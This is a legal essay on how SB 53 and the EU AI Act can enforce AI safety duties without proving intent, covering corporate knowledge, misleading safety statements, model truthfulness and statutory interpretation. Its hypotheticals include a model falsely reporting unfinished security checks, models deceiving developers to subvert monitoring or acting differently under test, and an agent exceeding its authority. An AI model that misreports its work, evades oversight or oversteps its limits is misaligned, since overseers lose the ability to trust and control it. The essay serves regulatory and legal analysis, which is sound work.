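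The good-faith exception gives almost the same results as negligence. The main differences are that it changes who has to prove the facts and doesn't protect an insincere speaker whose statement looked reasonable. In practice, a regulator enforcing SB 53 can concentrate on whether anybody checked the announcement against the log, because the press officer's sincerity will not protect the company if nobody did.

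If liability requires knowledge, the company benefits from keeping its press office ignorant. Courts disagree about how far to combine employees' knowledge to prevent this. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a fraud case, another appeals court refused to add up employees' knowledge. It examined the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. Under the second approach, the state would want to know whether the manager briefed the press officer.

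Deliberate ignorance does not always protect a company from liability. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An email telling the press office not to open a test report would be good evidence of such steps, but the absence of any email would not.

Intent to deceive is even harder to prove. The manager may have known the phrase would mislead some readers but used it because every company did. The best evidence would be an earlier draft. If the manager had changed "an initial two-hour check by staff" to "completed pre-release testing", a court could readily infer that the change was meant to mislead.

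Strict liability is the easiest to enforce, but it would discourage the most speech. No developer can verify that its model "is not deceptive", so making that claim under strict liability would be unwise. Losing such claims might be an improvement if developers instead published what happened in their tests, but it would be a loss if they also stopped giving their best guesses about dangers that nobody can measure yet.

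### How courts work out what a company knew

Companies often phrase safety claims as beliefs. The defendant in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. The investors sued under a statute that does not require proof of intent.

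The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about what they knew or how they formed it. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A reasonable investor would expect the company to have made some legal enquiry, though not that every fact it knew supported its opinion, since serious opinions usually rest on mixed evidence.

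If a court applied this reasoning to SB 53, "we believe our model is safe to release" would imply that the developer had investigated the model's safety appropriately. The two-hour test would make the statement misleading, even if the speaker believed it. The state could prove this from the test log and expert evidence about normal practice, without showing what anyone thought. A developer could protect itself by also telling the public that its testing had been brief and had not involved specialists.

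Courts can also draw inferences from missing records. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are liable for failing to oversee a company only if they acted in bad faith, which is usually very hard to prove.

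The shareholder had obtained the records of Blue Bell's board. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received worrying reports for years, but the minutes did not show that they had told the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these allegations supported an inference of bad faith, because safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream. Blue Bell had manuals and government inspections, but the court held that routine compliance with food regulations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor safety themselves.

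The ruling allowed the case to proceed without finding that anyone had acted in bad faith. It concerns directors' duties to the company, and a shareholder could not use it to enforce SB 53. Its reasoning is still useful to an enforcer because the court treated the lack of a system as evidence about the people responsible for having one. Catastrophic risk is arguably as central to a frontier developer as listeria is to an ice cream maker. If a board's minutes never mentioned that risk, the directors would have trouble showing that they had tried to oversee it.

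The closest precedent for a published safety framework is *SEC v. SolarWinds*. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in the company's product and used it to enter customers' networks. The company's website had carried a "Security Statement" that described strong passwords and tight limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that internal messages and presentations described serious weaknesses in both.

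In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He found that the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases were too general for an investor to rely on. He let the fraud claim over the Security Statement continue because the statement's assertions were specific and the SEC had alleged facts suggesting that the head of security knew they were wrong. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case before trial, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

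The case suggests that a detailed framework creates more risk of misstatement liability than a vague one, just as it creates more risk of breaching the duty to follow the framework. It also shows how much these cases depend on the enforcer's willingness to continue. The SEC gave up after two years, even though it had internal documents and a favourable ruling on its main claim.

### Asking whether the public was likely to be misled

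Consumer protection law mostly avoids the problem of proving intent because it focuses on how a practice is likely to affect its audience. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy since 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to them, and the commission does not have to prove intent. California's Unfair Competition Law similarly covers business practices that are likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. But the state's separate false advertising law requires that the company knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that its claim was misleading.

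California's pending suit against OpenAI relies partly on consumer protection law. SB 53 leaves such claims available because its good-faith exception removes only one kind of liability, and the Legislature expressly preserved the others. A developer might argue that the Legislature meant the exception to protect honest mistakes under other laws too. California courts do not apply the Unfair Competition Law to conduct that another statute clearly permits, but exempting conduct from one kind of liability does not amount to permitting it.

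The penalties can also be larger, because both California laws allow up to $2,500 per violation and a single campaign may contain many. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. Judges have wide discretion in counting violations, so a developer can't easily predict the penalty for one misleading announcement.

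This approach works best for statements to customers. A false claim made privately to a regulator doesn't deceive consumers, and a court may doubt that ordinary users noticed a sentence about red teams. The First Amendment also limits this approach, though it protects commercial speech less than other speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers.

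A developer's claim that it tested a model resembles Nike's claims about its factories. A prediction by the developer's chief executive about whether AI will escape human control looks more like a contribution to public debate. The US Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies when they were not fraudulent or commercial. SB 53's ban covers both kinds of statement. The good-faith exception helps California defend the ban, because strict liability for mistaken opinions about a contested danger would be much harder to justify.

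### Making the company prove its procedures

Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain has been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, even if its senior managers knew nothing about the fraud. The offence, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, applies to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The fine is unlimited.

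The prosecution need not show that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "reasonable procedures" to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Under government guidance, such procedures should include a risk assessment, staff training and regular monitoring. The organisation's guilt therefore depends on a process duty, but only after somebody has acted dishonestly.

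The prosecution must still prove dishonesty. A person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intend someone to gain or lose by it. If the press officer wrote the announcement sincerely and the manager had nothing to do with it, there is probably no fraud and the company needs no defence. If the manager supplied the wording to win customers, the prosecution may be able to prove fraud. To defend itself, the company would then have to show, for instance, that it required someone outside the product team to check safety claims before publication.

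A drafter could adapt this to AI by making a large developer liable for any materially misleading safety statement, regardless of anyone's intent, unless it proved that it had reasonable procedures for checking such statements. A developer could also know in advance what to do, which reduces the incentive to say nothing. The weakness, which Krawiec identified in American compliance programmes, is that a company could adopt a checking procedure that nobody takes seriously. The court would therefore have to examine how the procedure worked in the particular case, and should not accept a form that the manager signed for an absent reviewer.

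### Negligence under the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a provider can be fined only if it acted "intentionally or negligently", whether it breached its duties or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Act has no general equivalent of SB 53's ban on misleading public statements about risk, so a regulator would have to use European or national consumer law against such statements.

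In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what intention and negligence mean for a company. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a German property company about €14.5 million after finding that it had kept tenants' personal data for longer than necessary. A Berlin court ended the proceedings because German law required the authority to attribute the breach to an identified person, such as a manager.

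The EU court held that data protection law does not allow this requirement. A company is responsible for breaches by anyone acting for it in the course of its business, and an authority can fine it without naming that person or proving the management knew. But the court rejected strict liability. The authority must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, meaning the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised which law it was breaking.

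*Deutsche Wohnen* interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, and the court has not yet decided what the same words mean in the AI Act. It would probably take a similar approach, because Article 101 states the requirement more explicitly than the data protection rules do. If the Commission asked the developer in the two-hour test example how it had evaluated its model, an employee might answer that experts had tested it. The Commission would not have to find out whether the employee was lying, because a company with the test log in its own files could hardly have been unaware that the answer was wrong.

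The standard is more lenient where the science is unsettled. If a provider used a respected method that later turned out to miss a dangerous capability, it could argue that nobody could have known at the time that its evaluation was inadequate. The threshold would protect the provider from a fine, but the Commission could still order it to reduce the risk.

### Whether a process statute should disclaim any implication about honesty

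A legislature that wanted to keep motive out of compliance cases could add a clause stating that neither complying with the statute nor breaching it implies anything about a developer's honesty. The state could then use the log and the staff records to prove that the two-hour test broke the framework, and the company could admit the breach without admitting that it had deceived anyone. More companies might then settle early and correct the problem.

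A draft climate disclosure bill considered by the California Legislature had a narrower disclaimer. It required companies to affirm, "not under penalty of perjury", that their reports disclosed their climate-related financial risks. That wording removed one criminal penalty without implying that the affirmation was meaningless.

A disclaimer of any implication about honesty would do much more harm. The argument in *Omnicare* depends on what a reasonable reader takes a statement to imply. If the statute declared that publishing a framework or a compliance report implied nothing about honesty, a developer could argue that no reasonable reader would have relied on either. The developer could also ask a court to exclude the broken promise from a fraud or consumer protection case, even though the gap between the framework and the log may be the best evidence of what the company knew. The public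 would also have less reason to read the documents, although one of SB 53's stated aims is to increase public trust.

A process statute should therefore disclaim only the need to prove dishonesty. A suitable clause might read: "The state need not prove dishonesty to establish a breach of this section, and a breach does not by itself establish dishonesty. Nothing in this section limits liability for false or misleading statements, or the use of any record as evidence of what a developer knew." SB 53 does part of this by preserving duties and remedies under other laws, but it does not mention the use of records as evidence.

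Even this version has drawbacks. Defence lawyers would quote "does not by itself establish dishonesty" in every later fraud case, and the state would lose some of the bargaining power it gets from implying that the developer lied. But the state could penalise the developer for the two-hour test within months, using the documents alone, while it was still looking for the email that would show what the manager knew.

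## Duties about an AI system's own honesty and intent

If a law forbids an AI model itself to "deceive" people or to "intend" harm, the enforcer has only the model's outputs and actions as evidence, with no emails to search, and that evidence may fit several explanations.

Suppose a developer has a model run 200 security checks on a piece of software. The model reports that it completed them all, but the log shows only 140. The model may have lost track of a long task. Its training may have rewarded it for reporting that work was finished, whether or not it was. Or it may have had an aim that the other 60 checks would have obstructed. In ordinary speech, only the last case is clearly deception, but the report and the log are identical in all three.

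### Truthfulness and honesty

One way around the problem is to regulate what a system states, regardless of what it believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but not truthful. An honest system is also truthful if it has no false beliefs.

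An inspector can check whether a statement is true by comparing it with the world, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the system believes, and for many systems it is unclear what would count as a belief. Evans and colleagues give other reasons for regulating truthfulness first. An honesty rule would favour developers whose systems nobody can interpret, since nobody could prove those systems dishonest. It could also distort training, because a system that is rewarded for a useful falsehood and penalised for dishonesty can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. And in a network of AI systems, the part that makes a statement may lack information held elsewhere, like a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. Under a truthfulness rule, the company that built the network could still be responsible.

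No system can avoid every error, so the paper proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The assessment considers what information the system had, but not why it made the statement. The overnight report would probably count as a negligent falsehood, because current models can easily compare a log with a target of 200.

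This standard deliberately leaves out true statements that mislead, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. A report that "140 checks found no faults", with no mention of the other 60, would meet it. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading people like this, but they think a rule against it would be too vague to enforce fairly. They also worry that a political faction could capture the body that judges truth and use it to censor. That danger is much smaller for statements about a model's own actions than for statements about history or politics, because people can often check a model's actions against a log.

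### A duty to take care over the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want a broader rule to address "careless speech". They use the term for answers to factual questions that look authoritative but contain invented facts, lack context or a sign of uncertainty, rely on a single school of thought, or cite references that do not support the claim. The second version of the overnight report, which did not mention the 60 missing checks, would be careless speech even though it was true.

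Wachter and colleagues found few duties in EU law that would cover careless speech. The AI Act has no general duty to make models truthful. Liability law fits poorly because a claimant usually has to show a definite loss, while careless speech mostly causes harm gradually, as small errors spread through teaching, research and the training data of later models.

A German case offers a more promising precedent. A businessman sued Google because its autocomplete function suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that the software drew on other users' searches and was not designed to state facts, but held that the suggestions infringed his rights because users expected them to have some connection with him. The court required Google to act once it knew of a problem and to prevent similar ones, but not to filter suggestions in advance.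 It could therefore decide the case from the suggestions' effect on users and Google's response, without attributing any purpose to the software.

Wachter and colleagues would go further and require providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with the facts, draw on diverse sources, and report publicly on how they did so. The duty falls on the company and partly concerns process, so a regulator could check some of it from records. Whether an answer left out "vital context" is much harder to judge, and Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid that vagueness. The narrower rule is the better starting point for a safety statute because the most important false statements concern what the model did.

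### Risky agents without intentions

Truthfulness rules do not help when an existing law makes liability depend on intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. He was later arrested with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. A person who wrote the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but that offence requires an intention to assist or encourage, and the law does not recognise such an intention in software.

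In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare an AI program to an agent that acts for somebody, has no intentions of its own and creates risks for others. They argue that courts should hold the people who design, maintain and use the program responsible under objective standards, which apply regardless of anyone's state of mind, instead of looking for intentions in the program.

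Under this approach, when a legal rule cannot work without an intention, a court would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When the law would require a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the court would ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. If the law holds humans to a stricter standard than reasonable care, that standard would still apply, so a company could not escape the high duties of a financial adviser by replacing the adviser with software.

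Their main example is defamation. A model asked to list a person's crimes might invent some. If the person is a public figure, American law requires proof that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for a language model, which does not research a story as a journalist does. They would ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its output, much as a court asks whether a product's design is defective.

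Ayres and Balkin also explain why the usual reasons for requiring proof of a guilty mind do not apply. The US Supreme Court requires such proof in some speech cases because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued, but its developer has both. A company that faces negligence claims over crimes its program invented may block every question about crime, which would also deprive users of accurate answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious libel because listeners might want to hear it, but this reply is weaker when the standard is only negligence. A defence for companies that took reasonable precautions would reduce the problem. Ayres and Balkin point to a 2023 bill by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner, which would have removed proof of intent from securities cases involving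 AI but spared anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

Presuming intent works well for deciding who pays for harm but badly for identifying unusually dangerous models. The overnight report would foreseeably lead the developer to believe that all 200 checks took place, so a court could presume that the model intended to mislead. The court would have to presume the same of a model that had merely lost count, so the word "deceptive" would no longer distinguish a model that meant to mislead from one that made a mistake.

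### AI agents that obey the law themselves

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law place duties on AI agents themselves, which it could do without granting them the rights of a legal person. The paper covers agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore do many things that would be illegal if a human did them. It argues that developers should design these agents to obey a broad range of laws, and so to refuse an illegal instruction even when the user insists.

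A law-following agent is meant to prevent harm by refusing to act unlawfully. Under the approach of Ayres and Balkin, a company that misuses an agent pays afterwards, which is inadequate if the harm is catastrophic or the company cannot pay. But many of the laws an agent would have to follow contain a mental element. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty, so somebody must decide what dishonesty means for software before anyone can train or test an agent to avoid it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists two candidates, a "reasonable robot" standard and a legal definition of algorithmic "intent". It also warns that obeying the law may not be enough, because billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that are destructive in combination.

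*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a way to govern agents directly without settling whether they have minds. If the law responds to harmful behaviour with sanctions that set back an agent's goals, an agent that pursues its goals competently has a reason to refrain. The law must be able to tell agents apart, because sanctioning a different agent would not deter the one that caused the harm. The approach also assumes that an agent's goals are stable enough for a sanction to affect them, which is itself a claim about the agent's dispositions.

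For now, the two approaches mostly lead to the same rule. A legislature that wants law-following agents has to require developers to build and test them, and a regulator can check only the design records and the results. The legislature can word the developer's duty in objective terms even if its aim is an agent with something like a conscience.

### Reading culpability from design choices and logs

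Several proposals from 2026 would replace intent with things a court can observe. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest using a system's persistence in pursuing a goal in place of intent, its ability to predict consequences in place of foresight, and its safety features in place of the standard of care. A court would use these to trace responsibility back to the people who built and used the system.

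In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so neither seems to have intended the copying. Under their approach, a court could examine how the system pursued its goal, whether it could predict that it would copy protected work, and whether anyone had built in a check. Safety features are probably the most useful evidence, because a person chose whether to include them. Persistence alone is a poor substitute for intent, since a chess program also pursues its goal persistently.

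Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes if enough listed factors were present, again without making the system a legal person. Krook would rely less on substitutes and proposes strict liability for users where risks are commonly known, intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and both corporate duties and strict liability for developers.

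Yao thinks courts should start with the log of what the user and the system did, because he considers both the user's private intentions and the model's internal workings "dead ends." In his example, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while the man slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court can compare the instruction with the commitment to find where the agent exceeded its authority without asking for confirmation, and it does not need to know what the agent was trying to do.

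That comparison is the most practical of these ideas for a safety regulator, because the regulator can check a log to see whether a model exceeded its permissions. The log is good evidence only if it comes from a separate system that the model cannot alter. Developers reported in 2026 that their models' written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence, so a court should be cautious about treating that reasoning as a confession.

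### SB 53's deceptive-techniques category

Deception by a model is the only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident that can alert the state before anybody gets hurt. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that late amendments limited the weight tampering and loss of control categories to cases involving death or injury.

The statute's wording, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mixes observable facts with questions about purpose and danger.

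| Words in the statute | What someone must decide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques" | Whether the conduct tended to mislead, or aimed to | Logs for the tendency; only inference for the aim |
| "against the frontier developer" | Who received the misleading information | Logs |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Whether subversion was the result or the purpose | Logs for the result; only inference for the purpose |
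| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | What the test was for | The test plan |
| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | How dangerous the model now appears | Expert opinion and earlier risk assessments |

The hardest word in the statute to interpret is "to". "She used a key to open the door" suggests both that she meant to open the door and that it opened. If a court requires a purpose, the state has to prove what the model was aiming to do. If a result is enough, the state can rely on the logs, but a failed attempt would not count, even though it may be the best warning the state will get. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the category as a model "deliberately" evading safeguards. The statute does not contain that word, and a court that wants the category to work should not add it.

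The exclusion for evaluations is easier to apply because it depends on what the developer designed the test to do, which a dated test plan would show. If a model misleads its developer during a programming test, the exclusion should not apply, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception.

Without the condition about increased risk, a developer might have to report trivial events, such as a model falsely claiming to have finished a routine task. But the condition also makes what is otherwise a process duty depend on a judgment about safety, and the developer is the first to make that judgment. A developer that has not yet decided whether the risk rose could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting period has not begun.

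It is also unclear what baseline the increase in risk should be measured against. An act of deception may change what the developer knows about the model without making the model any more dangerous. The most workable reading is that the incident must show the risk to be materially higher than the developer's last assessment stated. The state could then compare two documents, though experts would still have to judge whether the difference was material.

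The definition of catastrophic risk raises the problem of intent again. It includes unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft depend partly on a state of mind, so the same movement of a robot arm could be murder or an accident. A court would have to imagine a human with a particular intention, probably by asking what a person with the same information would normally have meant by the act. This is close to the presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose.

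### A version in observable terms

A drafter could avoid most of these questions with a clause like this:

"A developer must report any event in which a frontier model, without recorded permission, (a) gave the developer a false account of the model's own actions, or (b) disabled, altered or bypassed a safety control, or issued a command to do so. This duty applies only if the developer's framework relies on that account or control to limit a catastrophic risk. It does not apply to an event that a test's written plan provided for."

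Under this clause, the overnight report is reportable if and only if the framework relies on those security checks. The state would need the log, the framework and the test plan. Failed attempts count, because issuing the command is enough.

The link to the framework replaces the condition about increased risk and keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's models carry out a million internal tasks in a month and misreport their own actions in 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 false accounts. If the framework relies on the model's account in 2% of those cases, the developer has 20 events to report that month.

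The clause treats innocent and calculated mistakes alike, so many of the 20 reports would describe ordinary faults. It also misses accounts that are true but selective. Developers could reduce that gap with what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification, in which someone asks the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. A false answer about what the model did would then be reportable. The clause also gives developers a reason to name fewer controls in their frameworks. Developers with poor logs would find fewer contradictions, so the clause would need a separate duty to keep logs.

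The greatest loss is information about the model's aims, which matter because a model that misled its developer for a purpose may do so again in a different setting. A second clause could recover some of this information by requiring the developer to investigate each event with repeated trials. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without reference to belief, as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. One sign of such a lie is that, as circumstances vary, the statement changes with what benefits the system rather than with the facts.

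A developer could rerun the overnight task 100 times under instructions that reward a report of full completion, and 100 times under instructions that do not. If the model falsely claimed completion in 40 of the first set and two of the second, miscounting would be an unlikely explanation. The developer could report those figures without making a claim about the model's intent. If the two rates were the same, the regulator could not conclude that the original report was an honest mistake, because the model might behave differently if it recognised the rerun as a test.

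## How courts read a process duty when paperwork and practice differ

A developer can hardly dispute the facts once a regulator has the log of the two-hour test, but it can still dispute what its duty means. A court has to decide whether those two hours counted as "testing" and whether the developer "complied with" its framework, and two judges who agree on the facts may disagree on those questions.

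Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for the US Congress, introduces the problem with a rule lawyers have debated for decades, "No vehicles in the park." The rule plainly bans a family minivan, but it is less clear whether it bans a pushchair, an ambulance, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to display as a memorial. Purposive and textualist judges both try to carry out the legislature's decision, but the legislature usually had no view on the case in front of them. A purposive judge therefore asks what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve, while a textualist asks what a reasonable English speaker would mean by the words.

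### How a purposive judge reasons

Aharon Barak, president of Israel's Supreme Court until 2006, set out the purposive method in detail in *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005). A judge first finds every meaning the words can bear. Usually only one fits the facts, and then every method of interpretation gives the same answer. If several remain, the judge works out the statute's purpose and chooses the meaning that best serves it.

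Barak divides a statute's purpose into a subjective part, which is what the legislature actually wanted, and an objective part, which includes what a reasonable legislature would want from such a law and the basic values of the legal system. When the two conflict, the judge gives more weight to the legislature's actual aims if the statute is recent and specific, and less if it is old and general. The frontier AI laws are recent and fairly specific, so on this view the bargaining that produced them matters a good deal. Barak accepts that the method leaves judges some discretion.

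A judge is also limited to the meanings that a text's language allows. Barak thinks that a judge who goes beyond them is no longer interpreting the text. He treats filling a gap in a statute as a separate activity with its own rules, and a judge may not fill gaps in a criminal statute.

Barak used the same approach for contracts. In an Israeli case about housing construction, a lower court held that it could not consider a contract's purpose because the words were clear. According to the summary in Versa's *CA 4628/93*, a majority including Barak disagreed. On the lower court's reading, builders in development areas would have faced no sanction for finishing late, which would have defeated the agreement's purpose.

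American purposivists ask what problem Congress was trying to solve and whether a proposed reading fits its solution. Brannon quotes two mid-century scholars, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who presumed that legislators are "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise. Critics reply that hundreds of legislators rarely share one intention, and that the records of their debates often contradict each other.

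### How a textualist judge reasons

Nelson (2005) points out in *What Is Textualism?* that no textualist wants to separate words from their context and no critic of textualism thinks the words unimportant. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006) argues that the two schools differ in which kind of context they prioritize. Textualists give priority to semantic context, which is evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give priority to policy context, which is evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems.

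A textualist judge interpreting "testing" would start with its ordinary meaning and check whether engineers use it in a special sense. The judge would then look at how the statute uses the word elsewhere and apply the usual presumptions about drafting, such as that every word has some effect. If these steps gave a clear answer, the judge would stop there, even if that answer served the statute's aim badly.

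Manning defends this by arguing that statutes are compromises. Suppose some legislators want thorough safety tests, others want no new burdens, and they settle on a duty to test that sets no standard for the test. A judge who reads a standard into the statute to make models safer gives the first group something it failed to win. If judges routinely did this, Manning argues, legislators could no longer rely on wording to fix the limits of a deal.

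Textualists leave some room for purpose. Under a principle in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law* (2012), the best-known textualist handbook, a judge should favour a permissible reading that furthers the document's purpose over one that obstructs it. *Are We All Textualists Now?* (Kovner, 2026) sets out the strict conditions Justice Antonin Scalia attached to using purpose. The judge must draw the purpose from the text, describe it as concretely as possible, and never use it to contradict or supplement the words, except to correct an obvious drafting error. A textualist could therefore accept that a duty to test before release is meant to reveal something before release, but would not treat its purpose as "safety" and derive the rest of the duty from that.

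Kovner, a federal judge who once worked for Scalia, argues that the US Supreme Court does not keep to these conditions. In *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), the government wanted to deport a man for breaking a Kansas drug law, and the Court had to decide whether that law was one "relating to" drugs on the federal list. Although 297 of the 306 drugs that Kansas controlled were on that list, the Court said no, citing "context" and "history". In Kovner's view, the Court was inferring how far Congress would have wanted deportation to reach, which cannot be determined from the statute's words.

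*Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) catalogues choices that regularly divide modern textualists and that their theory does not settle. But Nelson finds that when the legislature's meaning is unclear, textualists are more likely than their rivals to choose the most rule-like reading. This matters for process duties because whether a developer ran a test is a more rule-like question than whether the test was good enough.

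### The two-hour test before each judge

In the original version of the case, both judges would find that the developer had not complied with its framework, which promised expert testing. The textualist needs only the ordinary meaning of "experts", and the purposive judge reaches the same answer without consulting the statute's aims.

If the developer had promised in its framework only that "we will test every high-risk model before release", the judges would probably disagree. The purposive judge would accept that "test" can mean anything from a brief trial to a serious search for dangers. But because SB 53 is meant to make developers manage catastrophic risks, and courts must construe it liberally, this judge would require a test that could at least have informed the decision to release. Two hours of work by people who might not recognise a dangerous answer would not meet that standard.

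A textualist judge would probably find no breach, because the ordinary meaning of "test" includes quick ones. People say they have tested a smoke alarm after pressing a button for a second. The judge would also notice that SB 53 mentions the "adequacy" of mitigations but sets no standard for the tests themselves.

The state would still have two textual arguments. It could call witnesses to show that, among AI developers, "pre-release testing" of a high-risk model means structured work by trained people. It could also argue that a test, like a fire extinguisher, is defined by its function. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch, a textualist, wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion that some kits of gun parts count as "weapons". He reasoned partly that words for manufactured things usually depend on what the things are for, so they may apply even to an unfinished object. The state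 could argue similarly that an exercise that could not have detected a danger was not a test for it.

| What the framework promised | What happened | Purposive judge | Textualist judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts will test the model" | Two hours by untrained staff | Breach | Breach |
| "Experts will test the model for 80 hours" | Two hours of expert testing, with other work logged as the remaining 78 | Breach | Breach |
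| "We will test the model" | Two hours by untrained staff | Probably a breach | Probably no breach, unless the trade uses "test" more strictly |
| "Available staff will test the model for up to two hours" | Two hours by untrained staff | No breach | No breach |

In the last row, the purposive judge can't read "comply with" to mean "do more than the framework promised". The state would have to argue instead that the document was too weak to count as a framework.

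The developer that padded its log loses before both judges because it did not do the work it recorded. A judge's method affects the outcome only when the developer did real work, did it badly, and had promised it in vague terms. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, accepts that no agreed method removes all uncertainty from such cases and that judges must ultimately exercise judgment.

### Cases in which courts looked past the documents

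British tax courts have long experience of arrangements that satisfy a statute only on paper. In *W.T. Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a farming company that owed tax on a large gain bought a ready-made series of transactions. The transactions produced a loss that the company wanted to deduct and a matching gain that it claimed was exempt. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the series as a whole instead of at each step and found that the company had suffered no real loss.

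Later judges often describe this approach in words that Justice Ribeiro wrote for Hong Kong's highest court in 2003. The Court of Appeal's *Altrad Services Ltd v HMRC* (2024) quotes him as asking whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". A regulator should keep these two steps separate, because only the purposive reading of the statute is controversial. Viewing a transaction realistically means finding out what happened, which a textualist can also do, since no theory of language requires a judge to believe a false log.

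A realistic view of the facts does not help the state if the statute sets a narrow test. In *Barclays Mercantile v Mawson*, an Irish gas company sold a pipeline to a Barclays subsidiary for about £91 million and leased it back. Barclays claimed tax relief for its spending. The first judge refused because the money had never left the network of agreements, according to the magazine *Taxation* (2002). The Court of Appeal reversed him later that year, explaining in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson, HM Inspector of Taxes* that the test depended on the purpose of the lessor's spending and that the benefit to the other side was irrelevant. The House of Lords agreed in a single opinion, *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004). Barclays really had bought a pipeline to lease out, and what the seller did with the price did not matter under the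 statute.

SB 53's four verbs work in the same way. Proof that no engineer ever read a developer's framework would be very useful to the state in a case about the duty to "implement" it, but would not help show that the developer failed to "publish" it.

On the day it decided *Mawson*, the House of Lords rejected another scheme in *Scottish Provident*. The taxpayer had arranged two options on government bonds that would almost certainly cancel out, and relied on the small chance that they would not. *Taxation* (2004) reports that the judges ignored this chance because the parties had inserted it deliberately and without commercial justification. A developer might similarly promise expert testing only for models that score above 90 on an internal benchmark, a threshold it chose because none of its models would reach it. A court that followed *Scottish Provident* would ask whether the threshold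 had any safety purpose.

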